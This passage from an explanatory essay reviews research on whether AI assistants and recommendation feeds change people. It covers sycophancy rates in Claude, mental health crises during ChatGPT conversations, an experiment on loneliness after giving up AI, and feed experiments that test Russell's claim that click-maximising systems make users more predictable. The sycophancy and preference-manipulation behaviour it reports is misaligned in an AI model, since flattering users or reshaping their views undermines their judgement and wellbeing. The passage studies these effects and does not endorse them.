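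Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily teach a model the behaviour that these ratings favour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (or reward model) on 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over someone's judgement. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make such behaviour much more or less common. Its developers wanted the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have partly offset users' taste for being told what to think.

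Rates of sycophancy also depend on the subject. In Anthropic figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures depend on what counts as sycophancy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that warmth and agreement are fine by themselves, and become sycophancy only when moving towards the user's view makes an answer less truthful or less careful. A classifier that looks for pushback could therefore label some replies about prayer sycophantic even though the user had said nothing that called for pushback.

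Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have become ill without ChatGPT.

### Changes that nobody intended

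A chatbot could also change people simply by being useful. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of the participants used AI mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with other people. Some had asked people for help with things they would normally have asked AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02).

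The effects are small and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they need replication. But random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the surveys, which also disagree with one another. In an earlier month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst social and mental outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Anthropic, in contrast, found that how much people used Claude.ai barely mattered.

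If Zhao and colleagues are right, people may be satisfied with an assistant for years without noticing that they see less of their friends. Their approval would then not reflect this loss, even though the assistant had never tried to influence them.

### Do recommendation feeds change what people want?

Recommender systems, which choose what billions of people see, have been in wide use for much longer than chatbots. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system designed to maximise clicks can change people as well as learn what they like. Making people more predictable helps the system because it can more easily find things they will click on. Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views may be more predictable, in which case the system would get more clicks by making people more extreme.

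Simulations of recommender systems have shown that the mechanism is possible. But it requires a system that is rewarded for later clicks, and many recommenders mostly optimise for what a person does next. Field experiments have also found little clear evidence of the political effects.

Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). People spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months there was no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of more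 than 23,000 users. This had no measurable effect on their political attitudes either.

These large, careful experiments count against the idea that feeds quickly reshape people's politics. They are less informative about slow changes, because most participants had already used ranked feeds for years. If those years had changed them, three months of something else might not change them back.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. People who switched away from it didn't move back, probably partly because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they switched.

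That shift was limited to some questions on one platform, and it doesn't show that the algorithm benefited from people's new opinions. None of these experiments measured whether people became more predictable, which is what Russell claimed. A platform could test this by giving new users different feeds for a year, then comparing how well the same model, with the same amount of data on each person, predicts what they click on next.
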